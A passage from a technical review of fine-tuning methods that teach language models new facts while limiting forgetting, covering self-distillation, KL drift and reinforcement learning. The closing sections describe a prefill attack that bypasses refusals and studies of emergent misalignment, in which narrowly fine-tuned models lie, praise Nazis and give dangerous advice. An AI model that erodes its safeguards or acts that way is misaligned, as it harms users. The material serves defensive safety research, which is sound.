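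Shenfeld and colleagues derived the method with reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best. They also found that a frozen reference gave stable training but lower scores, because it did not keup with what the model had learned, while using the current model as the reference made training unstable. The slowly moving average in the last step is a compromise between the two, so the reference can drift over a long run.

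To test knowledge injection, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on questions about natural disasters of 2025, which happened after its original training data ended. The model got every detail right in 89% of answers after SDFT and 80% after SFT, compared with 91% when the original model had the right article in its prompt. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT. When the reference model saw only the article, without the worked answer, SDFT's share of fully correct answers fell to 75%, below SFT's.

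Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting when teaching three skills, but not when teaching the disaster facts. On those skills, SDFT was the only method they tried that learned the new task without a significant loss on six general benchmarks. This may be partly because its target stays close to the original model. On a tool-use dataset, the original model solved 42% of problems without an example and 100% with one. The copy with the example had a KL divergence from the original of only 0.68, about half the 1.26 measured for a model after SFT.

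The prompt also determines how much of the old behaviour survives. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models the reference as a mixture of old and new behaviour whose proportions depend on the example it sees. *iSDFT* (2026) describes matching that reference in full as "a maximum-plasticity choice", because nothing keeps the model partway between the two. The model can also pick up unwanted habits. After training on references that had a document to read, it sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Ignoring the loss on the first few tokens mostly fixed this.

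SDFT needs a model that learns well from its prompt. On science questions it did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. It also uses about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time of SFT.

### Giving the factual tokens more weight

Most tokens in an answer carry no new fact, and a model that doesn't know a fact may never write a sentence that would contain it. *RoCo-ACE* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes SDFT to address both problems, using models that take images as well as text.

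The RoCo part weights each token of the model's answer by how much the added context raises its probability:

w = w₀ + β · max(0, Δ − τ), where Δ = ln p(token | with the correct answer) − ln p(token | without it)

Here w₀ is a minimum weight, β sets the strength of the effect, and τ is a threshold. If the model writes "Greece" and the context raises that word's probability from 0.1 to 0.97, Δ is 2.27 and the token gets extra weight. If it writes "Italy", Δ is −3.4 and the token gets only the minimum weight, even though the model most needs correcting there.

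The ACE part fills this gap with ordinary cross-entropy on the names, dates, numbers and short factual phrases in the correct answer. It gives more weight to those that the model left out, and the remaining words of the correct answer serve only as context. Here are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on recent news and entities. Retention is the average of six benchmarks, mostly of visual reasoning:

| Training | New facts | Retention |
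|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 | 57.2 |
| Ordinary SFT | 20.1 | 31.8 |
| SDFT | 20.9 | 55.1 |
| RoCo alone | 23.7 | 56.6 |
| ACE alone | 25.1 | 53.6 |
| RoCo and ACE | 27.6 | 56.5 |

Surprisingly, ACE-only training taught more than SFT and caused only 3.6 points of forgetting instead of 25.4, even though it uses no reference model. It still trains on names and dates, which are presumably among the hardest tokens to predict, so most of SFT's damage here seems to have come from imitating the rest of the answer. Someone who cannot use a reference model could get much of the benefit by training only on the words that state the facts.

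A control experiment supports the explanation for RoCo. When Hong and colleagues gave the reference a correct answer from a different example, accuracy on new facts fell from 27.6 to 18.5, while retention stayed at 56.8. Giving the reference the right fact therefore matters for learning but not for retention. The combined method still answered just over a quarter of the questions about new facts correctly, so it is far from solving knowledge injection for this kind of model.

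### Mixing tokens from two copies

*MixSD* uses the frozen model to write new training answers, then trains on them with ordinary cross-entropy. An expert copy of the model has the correct answer in its prompt, and a naive copy has only the question. Both see the same answer so far, and each proposes a next token. The code adds the expert's token with probability 1 − λ or the naive copy's with probability λ, then repeats. Here λ is a mixing rate, not a penalty weight.

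For Bergadena, the two copies may both generate "Bergadena is in", but then one continues with "Greece" and the other with "Italy". With equal mixing, the code would pick the wrong country about half the time, so it checks each finished answer, makes up to ten more attempts if the answer is wrong, and drops the example if they all fail. This filter keeps the fact in the training data while the naive copy influences the wording around it. The expert copy also writes in the model's own style, so even a mixing rate of zero differs from ordinary SFT.

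The main test used invented facts about fictional people, places and organisations. Each cell gives the percentage of new facts recalled, then the average over five general benchmarks (three of mathematics, one of code, and MMLU):

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 56.5 | 0 / 82.6 | 0 / 72.2 |
| Ordinary SFT | 99 / 14.3 | 100 / 43.2 | 100 / 46.1 |
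| On-policy self-distillation | 99 / 5.1 | 100 / 60.6 | 99 / 61.8 |
| MixSD, λ = 0 | 96 / 8.6 | 99 / 76.4 | 100 / 66.7 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 100 / 39.9 | 94 / 74.3 | 99 / 70.0 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 97 / 40.3 | 89 / 77.5 | 97 / 72.4 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.7 | 71 / 36.1 | 85 / 79.9 | 73 / 70.8 |

With equal mixing, the 8-billion-parameter model learned 97% of the facts with no loss in its average score. The smallest model lost over a quarter of its average score, compared with three quarters under SFT. On-policy self-distillation did even worse than SFT on the smallest model, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that small models make poor references. The self-distillation baseline also used a frozen reference, which they had found to work less well than a moving one.

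Most of equal mixing's advantage over SFT in the averages came from mathematics, and the advantage was less clear for knowledge. On MMLU, the only one of the five benchmarks that mainly tests knowledge, equal mixing beat SFT on the largest model (71.5 against 67.4), tied with it on the smallest, and did worse on the middle one (59.9 against 68.1).

Much of the damage from SFT was a change in behaviour. After SFT on a larger set of invented facts, 50.7% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on MMLU contained names from the fictional world. Another 48.0% were answers in the format of the training data, with no reasoning. Only 0.4% were ordinary mistakes. With MixSD, at least 71% were ordinary mistakes, much as in the original model.

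The improbable tokens to which *MixSD* attributes forgetting made up a smaller share of the mixed answers. In the SFT answers, 28% to 42% of tokens had a probability below 0.034% under the original model, compared with 4% to 8% in the mixed answers at λ = 0.3. But the number of these tokens barely fell for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 1,027 to 1,000 with equal mixing, and rose from 572 to 2,339 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The share fell because the answers became much longer. The largest model's training text grew from about 2,500 tokens to about 28,500, nearly all of it easy for the model to predict. MixSD may therefore work partly as replay, with each new fact surrounded by the model's own writing. Comparing it with SFT on short answers plus the same amount of self-written text would test this, but the paper doesn't include that comparison or one with a drift penalty.

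The paper does compare MixSD with MEMIT, the editing method described earlier. On 100 changed facts, MEMIT taught Qwen3-8B 70% of the new answers and left its general average at 71.4, while MixSD at λ = 0.3 taught it 99% and left the average at 70.0. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, MEMIT taught 60% of the changes and kept the average at 55.1, while MixSD reduced the average to 17.6. Editing is therefore much safer for the small model if learning 60% of the changes is enough.

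### A measure of which weights moved

*MixSD* also asks whether forgetting depends on how far the weights move or on which weights move. It uses the Fisher information, as EWC does, to define an alignment ratio:

R = (Σᵢ Fᵢ Δθᵢ² / Σᵢ Δθᵢ²) / (average of Fᵢ over all weights)

The numerator is the average sensitivity of the weights, counting each in proportion to the square of its change. Dividing it by the plain average gives R, which is 1 if the change is unrelated to sensitivity and doesn't depend on the overall size of the change. In a model with two weights whose sensitivities are 9 and 1, changing only the more sensitive weight gives R = 9/5, or 1.8, changing only the other gives 0.2, and changing both equally gives 1.

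Across 40 to 45 checkpoints for each model size, R correlated with the drop in general benchmark scores at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57. The squared distance the weights had moved correlated with it at only 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10. In many runs, SFT moved the weights less than the other methods but caused more forgetting. Distance alone is therefore a poor predictor of forgetting, which is another reason to doubt a plain ℓ2 penalty.

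R has exceptions too. On the small set of invented facts, on-policy self-distillation gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model the lowest R of the four methods compared, 0.49, but also the largest drop, 51.5 points. It had moved the weights about twenty times as far as SFT in squared distance, which R does not take into account. Multiplying R by the squared distance does not solve the problem. The product is proportional to the quadratic approximation of output drift, and for the 8-billion-parameter model it was slightly higher with equal mixing (80) than with SFT (72), even though SFT caused a 26-point drop and equal mixing caused none.

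The sensitivities came from 979 examples from the same five benchmarks used to measure forgetting. R therefore describes sensitivity on those tasks, and someone without a list of abilities to protect could not compute it the same way. R is more useful for explaining a finished run than for choosing a penalty in advance.

### Long reasoning and real facts

A reference model that has the answer in its prompt doesn't need to work it out, so it may write a shorter or more confident argument than a model that has to search for the answer. A model trained to match it could learn to check its work less. *MixSD* cites *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) for the observation that results vary between models and datasets.

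Its own results show large losses on the problems that need the longest reasoning. After on-policy self-distillation on the invented facts, Qwen3-8B fell from 91.8% to 88.2% on school mathematics and from 26.0% to 9.4% on AIME 2024, where it scored lower than after SFT. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 62.9% to 15.0% on AIME. Mixing in the naive copy's tokens prevented most of these losses, and Qwen3-8B's AIME score ended slightly higher than it began. Those tokens may help because they come from a copy that has not seen the answer.

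Shenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found that SDFT helped. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, on medical questions whose example answers contained no reasoning. SFT lowered its medical accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its answers by 29%, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened answers by 9%. But these scores measure reasoning on the subject being taught, where the worked answers help, while the AIME scores measure it on an unrelated subject, so a model could improve on the first and decline on the second. DiSC avoided serious harm to mathematics after training on either of its subjects. Qwen3-8B, tested with its long reasoning switched on, scored 79.7% in mathematics before training, 77.8% after training on the news stories and 80.2% after training on the biomedical documents.

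Matching probabilities can also preserve reasoning but leave the model with fewer of the new facts. In one variant, *MixSD* replaced cross-entropy on the expert's tokens with a forward KL loss over the reference's 64 most likely tokens. On the two larger models, the versions with one answer per question kept general averages of 64.5 to 78.7 but taught only 34% to 37% of the invented facts, compared with 99% to 100% for cross-entropy on the expert's tokens.

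The gap remains with real questions. After one pass of training on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 obscure factual questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 2.5% to 16.8% with SFT, 8.3% with on-policy self-distillation and 9.3% with equal mixing. Its general average was 30.4 after SFT and 70.0 after equal mixing, so equal mixing preserved almost all of the model's general performance but taught it about half as much. More passes might close the gap, as they did for the invented facts, but they would also allow more forgetting.

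## Whether small output drift means little forgetting

Researchers often take a small KL divergence from the original model as a sign that training has caused little forgetting. *GFT* (2026), for example, uses the average KL divergence on the training data as a proxy for forgetting. The argument for doing so rests on four claims:

1. Forgetting is a change in the model's outputs on old tasks.
2. Drift on the new training text predicts that change.
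3. The drift causes the forgetting, so reducing drift reduces forgetting.
4. The model can learn the new knowledge with little drift.

### Changed outputs and lost answers

A test score depends only on the model's outputs, so it can't fall unless the outputs on the test questions change. *TMS* (2026) and Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, use this to limit how far a score can fall. If each answer scores between 0 and 1 and the model samples its answers, then

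fall in average score ≤ √(KL/2)

where KL compares the two models' distributions over whole answers, averaged over the test questions. (The limit in *TMS* is twice as high.) If answers are one token long and KL is 0.01, the average score can fall by at most 7 points. If answers are 100 tokens long and KL is 0.01 at each token, the total is 1 and the limit is 71 points, so it gives little protection to long answers.

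The limit also applies to an average, so it doesn't protect any particular fact. Here are three ways a model's predictions might change over 1,000 tokens:

| Change | Average forward KL | Most likely tokens that change |
|---|---|---|
| At one token, France falls from 0.90 to 0.05, Italy from 0.08 to 0.05, and Greece rises from 0.02 to 0.90 | 0.0026 | 1 |
| At every token, the favourite falls from 0.90 to 0.877 | 0.0026 | 0 |
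| At every token, two candidates at 0.51 and 0.49 swap places | 0.0008 | 1,000 |

In the first case the model now places Paris in Greece, but the average is the same as in the second case, where it has lost nothing. The third case has the smallest average, yet every greedy answer changes. Sampled answers would hardly be affected, since the answer that was previously most likely still appears 49% of the time. Real models never have such near-ties everywhere, but the facts Kaplan and colleagues classed as MaybeKnown are probably closer to this than the HighlyKnown ones. For facts, the first claim is true of each question separately, but an average over many tokens can hide the loss of a fact.

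### A bias towards numbers

A model's outputs can change without the model losing knowledge. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught five skills, one after another, to models that take images and text. The skills included counting objects, naming bird species and reading clocks. They tracked forgetting on eight general benchmarks.

They suspected that training on a narrow task biases a model towards that task's kind of answer. To test this, they trained a model to count and then had it caption ordinary pictures. One caption read "There are 2 photos in the photo". At each position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any number, then averaged over positions. This average rose as general scores fell, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across training steps and methods.

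Training the model on the next skill, without any old data, restored some of the lost performance. The knowledge must therefore have survived, much as old representations remained after the old behaviour was lost in the artificial-grammar experiment.

Zhu and colleagues also tried Li and Hoiem's distillation penalty, computed on the new training examples. It penalised differences from the outputs the model gave before training on the current skill. In the counting test, the penalty kept the probability of numbers and the general scores close to their original values, and the model still learned to count. Over the whole sequence of skills, the penalty reliably reduced forgetting, though the model learned somewhat less.

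The counting probe measures drift on captions, which were not part of the new task. Its results are good evidence that forgetting is associated with changed outputs on old kinds of text, but they don't show whether drift on the new text is enough to predict forgetting.

### Drift on the new task as a predictor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that small output drift means little forgetting. They first compared SFT with reinforcement learning, mainly using GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

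They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, with dozens of settings, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. With GRPO, general scores barely changed as the model improved at the new task. SFT could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting. A robot model learning to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

To find out why, they built a small experiment they could repeat hundreds of times. A network had to label pictures of handwritten digits, and any label with the same parity as the digit shown counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all acceptable for a picture of a 4. The network first learned this task and clothes recognition together, from 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothes. They then trained it on digits alone and measured forgetting as the fall in its accuracy on clothes.

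One SFT version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another chose at random between 0 and 4 or between 1 and 5. GRPO rewarded any correct label. The methods traded learning against forgetting differently, but when the team plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digit pictures, all the runs fell along one curve. They then compared forward KL with other predictors, fitting a quadratic curve to each:

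| Measure of change | Variance in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 96% |
| Reverse KL | 93% |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute changes in probability) | 80% |
| Weights, ℓ2 weighted by Fisher information | 58% |
| Weights, spectral norm | 58% |
| Output probabilities, ℓ2 | 56% |
| Hidden activations, ℓ2 | 55% |
| Hidden activations, ℓ1 | 52% |
| Weights, ℓ1 | 34% |

KL predicted forgetting clearly better than the measures based on weights and activations did, but forward KL was only slightly better than reverse KL. This comparison covers only the toy network. For language models, forward KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues report no matching figures for the other measures. They attribute the weaker fit than in the toy network to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. Some of the fit may also come from GRPO having both low KL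 and little forgetting, which would produce a correlation even if KL didn't predict forgetting among runs of the same method.

The poor result for activations may depend on how they are measured. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotations, computed on a few hundred images from the new task. The paper found changes in the weights misleading. Among runs with nearly the best accuracy on a texture dataset, choosing the one whose weights had changed least gave 23.0% retention, when 86.2% was possible. Shenfeld and colleagues found something similar with a related measure on Wikipedia text, where similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

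### Why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a training step amounts to sampling answers, keeping the right ones and moving the model towards them. If the model is right with probability s, keeping only the right answers divides the probability of each by s. The resulting distribution is the closest to the model in reverse KL of all distributions that give only right answers, at a distance of −ln s.

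For example, suppose a network sees a 4 and gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. Any even digit counts as right, so the network is right 80% of the time. Keeping only the even digits raises each one's probability to 0.2, at a KL of −ln 0.8, or 0.22, from the original distribution. SFT that always uses the label 0 aims for a distribution that is also always right but has drifted much further, at a KL of −ln 0.16, or 1.83.

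Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated steps lead to the closest model that is always right, if the set of possible models has a convenient mathematical shape. They acknowledge that neural networks generally lack this shape. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while their rule for predicting forgetting uses forward KL.

An experiment on the chemistry questions supports the explanation. SFT on right answers the model had just written worked much like GRPO, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers worked much like ordinary SFT. The advantage therefore comes from training on the model's current answers, and doesn't require making wrong answers less likely.

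*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* reaches a related result for a model with separate old and new behaviours. Training with forward KL on only new data removes the old behaviour's share of the probability, while training with reverse KL preserves it. However, the reverse KL target explicitly includes the old behaviour, so the direction of KL alone doesn't explain the protection.

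### Later tests of the prediction

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that GRPO had lower KL and less forgetting than SFT. Across all their models, methods and tasks, though, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52, equivalent to 27% of the variance. Some of their results for Qwen 2.5-1.5B-Instruct show why:

| New task and training | Forward KL | Average drop on other tasks (points) |
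|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge, SFT on the model's own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge, SFT on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Instruction following, SFT on a larger model's answers | 47.8 | 6.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles, GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

The run with the lowest KL here had the most forgetting. The KL values are probably sums over whole answers, since those for SFT on the arithmetic puzzles range from about 800 to 1,255. Tasks with longer answers would therefore tend to have higher KL. Averaging per token might make the tasks easier to compare, but it wouldn't explain the first two rows, which use the same task.

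*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) tested a method that trains a model by trying random changes to its weights. As KL rose, accuracy on the old task fell. Under GRPO, KL and old-task accuracy were not associated. That isn't strong evidence against the rule that small drift means little forgetting, because the GRPO models kept their old performance, which left little forgetting to predict.

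*CRAFT* (2026) found that larger KL went with less forgetting across 11 tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.65. This is because the method measures KL after training on each task but before merging the update into shared weights, and the merge gives less weight to updates with more drift. The KL values therefore don't measure drift in the merged model. A developer who merges or edits a model after training should measure drift again afterwards.

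The test closest to knowledge injection is by Padmanabhan and colleagues, who measured KL on the new documents for six training methods. These are its correlations with forgetting:

| Model and documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, biomedicine | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
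| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, biomedicine | −0.55 | −0.40 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, because with only six points a correlation would have to be beyond about ±0.81. They don't support the rule for documents, but they are too imprecise to refute it.

For facts, the test with invented places is stronger evidence against a link between output drift and forgetting. The model learned every place's country, whether the places had realistic names or random identifiers, so its outputs on the new questions must have changed a great deal either way. Yet only the realistic names caused much forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues don't report KL on the new questions, but it would have to differ greatly between the two sets to explain the difference in forgetting. Luo and colleagues argue that drift on new data can stand in for drift on old data only when the new and old data are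 similar enough. In the invented-places test, this similarity seems to matter more than the amount of drift on the new questions.

### Experiments that change the amount of drift

To test whether drift causes forgetting or only correlates with it, Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the drift directly. In the digit experiment, they calculated the labels that would make the network always right while changing its outputs as little as possible. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is good causal evidence for the toy network, because only the labels differed from ordinary SFT.

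The same idea has not worked as well in language models. Chen and colleagues had each model write five answers to every question, then trained it on the correct ones. These answers roughly follow the distribution the theory recommends, which is that of the original model's own correct answers. But after training on multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on a larger model's answers. Its KL was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO, so training towards a nearby distribution did not keep the model close to where it started.

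Thinking Machines had seen the same problem when training Qwen3-32B on its own fixed answers. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data helped a lot. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen models trained this way matched or exceeded SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting.

Penalties that reduce drift on the new text have had mixed results. In the grid of settings that Riemer and colleagues tried, a larger penalty weight consistently meant less forgetting when there was no web text. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with much less consistent results:

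| Documents and training | New material | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, tested on news | 26.4 | 72.7 | 37.2 |
| News, no penalty | 44.6 | 64.4 | 23.9 |
| News, KL penalty | 37.4 | 70.0 | 36.2 |
| Original model, tested on biomedicine | 67.8 | 72.7 | 37.2 |
| Biomedicine, no penalty | 73.1 | 70.9 | 29.7 |
| Biomedicine, KL penalty | 67.8 | 67.0 | 28.2 |

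On the news data, the penalty recovered most of the lost skills but reduced learning by 40%. On biomedicine, it prevented all learning and left the skills slightly weaker than they were without the penalty.

In reinforcement learning, penalising output changes on the new task seems to matter less. Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO and saw similar learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. When Luo and colleagues trained models on five recent image-reasoning tasks in sequence, reinforcement learning did cause substantial forgetting. The usual KL penalty did not reduce it, and made the models learn less.

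These failures don't show that drift is harmless, because each penalty applied to new-task text and could leave the outputs on old tasks free to change. When Marek and colleagues applied a KL penalty to text resembling the original training data, it nearly eliminated forgetting. The causal claim is therefore well supported for drift on the old tasks, where the limit on score changes applies directly. For drift on new text, the claim depends on how far outputs on new and old-task text change together, which is why a penalty on questions about places can protect facts about other places.

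### Forgetting under on-policy self-distillation

On-policy self-distillation can cause severe forgetting even though it trains on the model's own answers, so it might seem to be an exception. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared GRPO with SDPO, a close relative of SDFT in which the reference copy sees a solution or feedback. They trained models with each method on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order.

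SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first. With a frozen reference, it raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. After all four stages, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score was 9.9%, below the original model's 48.9%. When the reference moved 5% of the way towards the trained model at each step, SDPO's performance fell to nearly zero after the third stage. GRPO ended above the original model in every category.

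This is probably not strong evidence against the link between drift and forgetting, because SDPO's drift seems to have been high. The weights and the embeddings of the models' answers to mathematics problems both changed more under SDPO than under GRPO. Wang and colleagues' argument about KL itself is theoretical. They prove that SDPO's target is generally further from the original model than it needs to be for the same success rate. The extra distance is the KL divergence between SDPO's target and the closest successful alternative, summed over the tokens of an answer.

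To see where this extra drift comes from, suppose a model is equally likely to use either of two correct wordings. A copy that has read a worked solution may give the solution's wording a probability of 0.9. Training the model to match that probability adds 0.37 to the KL without making any answer more correct. SDPO does this matching at every token, while a reward for the final answer is the same for either wording.

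Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone, then recovered some of the accuracy it had lost on other tasks by moving its weights halfway back to their original values. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%, and accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 74.5% to 76.4%, compared with 81.6% originally. This supports the idea that drift causes forgetting, although moving the weights back also reverses part of the learning.

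Wang and colleagues measured how far each test's text was from the training text and found that scores mostly rose on the nearest and farthest tests and fell most on those in between. They suggest that these middle tests are close enough to the training text to be affected by training but too different to benefit. So you can't tell from a single KL value for the new task which old abilities are at risk.

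### Drift when learning a skill and when learning a fact

The formula −ln s also gives the minimum drift that learning requires. If a model already solves a problem half the time, the closest model that always solves it is at a reverse KL of 0.69, spread over the whole answer. If the model initially gives the right answer to a factual question a probability of 0.001, the reverse KL is 6.9, nearly all of it at the token where the right answer first differs from the model's guess. Reinforcement learning cannot reduce this drift by choosing a more probable right answer, because there is only one.

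It would also rarely find that answer. With 64 attempts per question, the number Shenfeld and colleagues used, at least one would be right only about 6% of the time. If every attempt is wrong, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO.

Making a new answer the most likely one requires less drift than making it certain. Suppose the reference model gives Italy 0.6, Spain 0.3 and Greece 0.1. Raising Greece until all three are equally likely takes a reverse KL of 0.24, compared with 2.30 for making Greece certain. But if Greece starts at 0.001 and Spain at 0.399, making all three equally likely takes 1.68. Teaching the model an arbitrary fact that it considers very unlikely therefore requires a large change in the output probabilities at the answer, whatever the training method.

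A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that on-policy training loses its advantage when the new behaviour is this distant. They represented old and new behaviour as two bell curves. Reverse KL training, their stand-in for reinforcement learning, mostly preserved the old curve while moving the new one to its target. As they moved the target further away, reverse KL training began to cause forgetting too.

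A model can often learn skills with much less change to its outputs. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the attention layers of one model, it gained 24.9 points on the new skills and lost 0.6 on the general benchmarks. When they trained all of its language layers, it gained 31.8 points and lost 23.3. But when Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of their model, it learned just 1% of the new facts, so a method's success at teaching skills with little drift is weak evidence that it will also teach facts.

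The fourth claim is therefore false for an arbitrary fact if it includes drift on the new answer. It can still be true of the model's other outputs. With Kaplan and colleagues' penalty, for example, the model learned most of the new facts and kept most of its old ones. Low drift on the new answers may just mean that the model hasn't learned them. A better check is to ask the model a few thousand questions about similar entities before and after training, and count how many answers changed from correct to wrong.

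## Keeping safety behaviour in place during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change which requests a model refuses, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations. The model complied with harmful requests in 1.5% of tests before this training and 23.4% afterwards.

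They trace much of this fragility to the first few words of a reply. A chat model refuses mainly by opening with words like "I cannot", and if its reply starts another way, little else prevents a harmful answer. When they wrote the first five tokens of a harmful answer for the model, it complied in 42.1% of tests.

Their remedy, an early relative of the drift penalties now in use, is strict only about those first five tokens. It multiplies each token's ordinary training gradient by

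w = 2 / (1 + (p/q)^β)

where p and q are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to the training token. The weight w is 1 at the start, when p equals q, and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was, w is 0.02 at β = 2 but still 0.89 at β = 0.1.

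After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2 complied with harmful requests in 88.9% of tests with ordinary SFT and 4.6% with this constraint. When the model was trained to summarise conversations, the constraint cut compliance from 23.4% to 3.2% and lowered the quality score only from 51.7 to 50.1. The constraint would suit knowledge injection less well, because a short factual answer often fits within the first five tokens. Ouyang and Wang (2026) instead keep the model's confidence on safety-related tokens steady.

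### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a broader problem than weakened refusals. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in many other ways. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original example, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

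*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models. Stopping training early usually prevented it and kept over 90% of the performance on the new task.

Forgetting of earlier safety training may explain some of the misalignment that follows fine-tuning on harmful data, but probably not most of it. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful and harmless versions of the same kinds of data. After training on harmless code, 1.3% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.0% after training on insecure code and 0.1% before training. With legal, medical and security advice, at most 0.3% of answers were misaligned after training on the harmless versions, compared with 20% to 26% after training on the harmful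 ones.

### Four safeguards compared

Kaczér and colleagues then tested four safeguards that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models:

- A KL penalty with λ = 0.1 compares the model with the original on the training text.
- LDIFS, the feature-distance penalty from vision, compares their hidden representations at every fifth layer.
- SafeLoRA takes the weight differences between the chat model and its pretrained version as safe directions. After training, it projects onto them any part of the update that strays too far.
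- Interleaving adds 5% more training examples, all harmless requests with good answers.

Another model judged the answers to general questions and to questions from the field of the training data. A good safeguard should reduce misaligned answers to the general questions only. Misaligned answers in the trained field show that the model has learned what the data teach. These are averages over the four harmful datasets, in per cent:

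| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8 | 3.3 | 20.5 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |

The KL penalty prevented over 90% of the emergent misalignment but also almost half of the learning. At λ = 0.03, it reduced learning very little but prevented only about 40% of the misalignment. At λ = 1, the model learned almost nothing. Interleaving prevented nearly as much misalignment without reducing learning, but it left many answers incoherent. In a 32-billion-parameter model, an on-policy version of interleaving lowered the share of incoherent answers from 7.4% to 1.8%, while misalignment stayed about the same.

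LDIFS had no visible effect at any weight from 0.01 to 1, so the penalty was probably too weak. The result is poor evidence against penalties on hidden representations in general.

The team also trained the model on two harmless tasks. One was arithmetic with the symbols swapped, so that + might mean multiply. After ordinary SFT, the model scored 30% to 38% on the three swapped versions, and three of the safeguards gave similar scores. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training.

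That effect is much stronger than the single-token arithmetic predicts for λ = 0.1. The code may have summed the penalty over tokens, or one pass through the data may have been too short.

The other task was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model's score rose from 0% to 44.6% with the KL penalty and to 41.6% without it. Kaczér and colleagues treat this as a test of learning new knowledge, but every answer is a phrase from the passage, so the model may mostly have learned the answer format.

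### A penalty on other subjects

Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty on the harmful examples, where it directly opposes what the model is being trained to do. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) computed it on questions and answers about other subjects. The model was trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. For each example, GPT-4o wrote a parallel question in another field, such as finance, with a good and a bad answer. The penalty compared the trained model with the original on a mixture of those answers.

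| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice in other fields | under 5% | 0% |
| KL penalty on other fields | up to 65% | 0% |

Simple mixing never confined the behaviour to medicine. When a sixth of the data was bad advice, the model was already misaligned in general, and with a smaller share it did not effectively learn to give bad medical advice. The penalty may work better because it also discourages the model from making bad answers in other fields more likely, while mixing only trains it on good ones.

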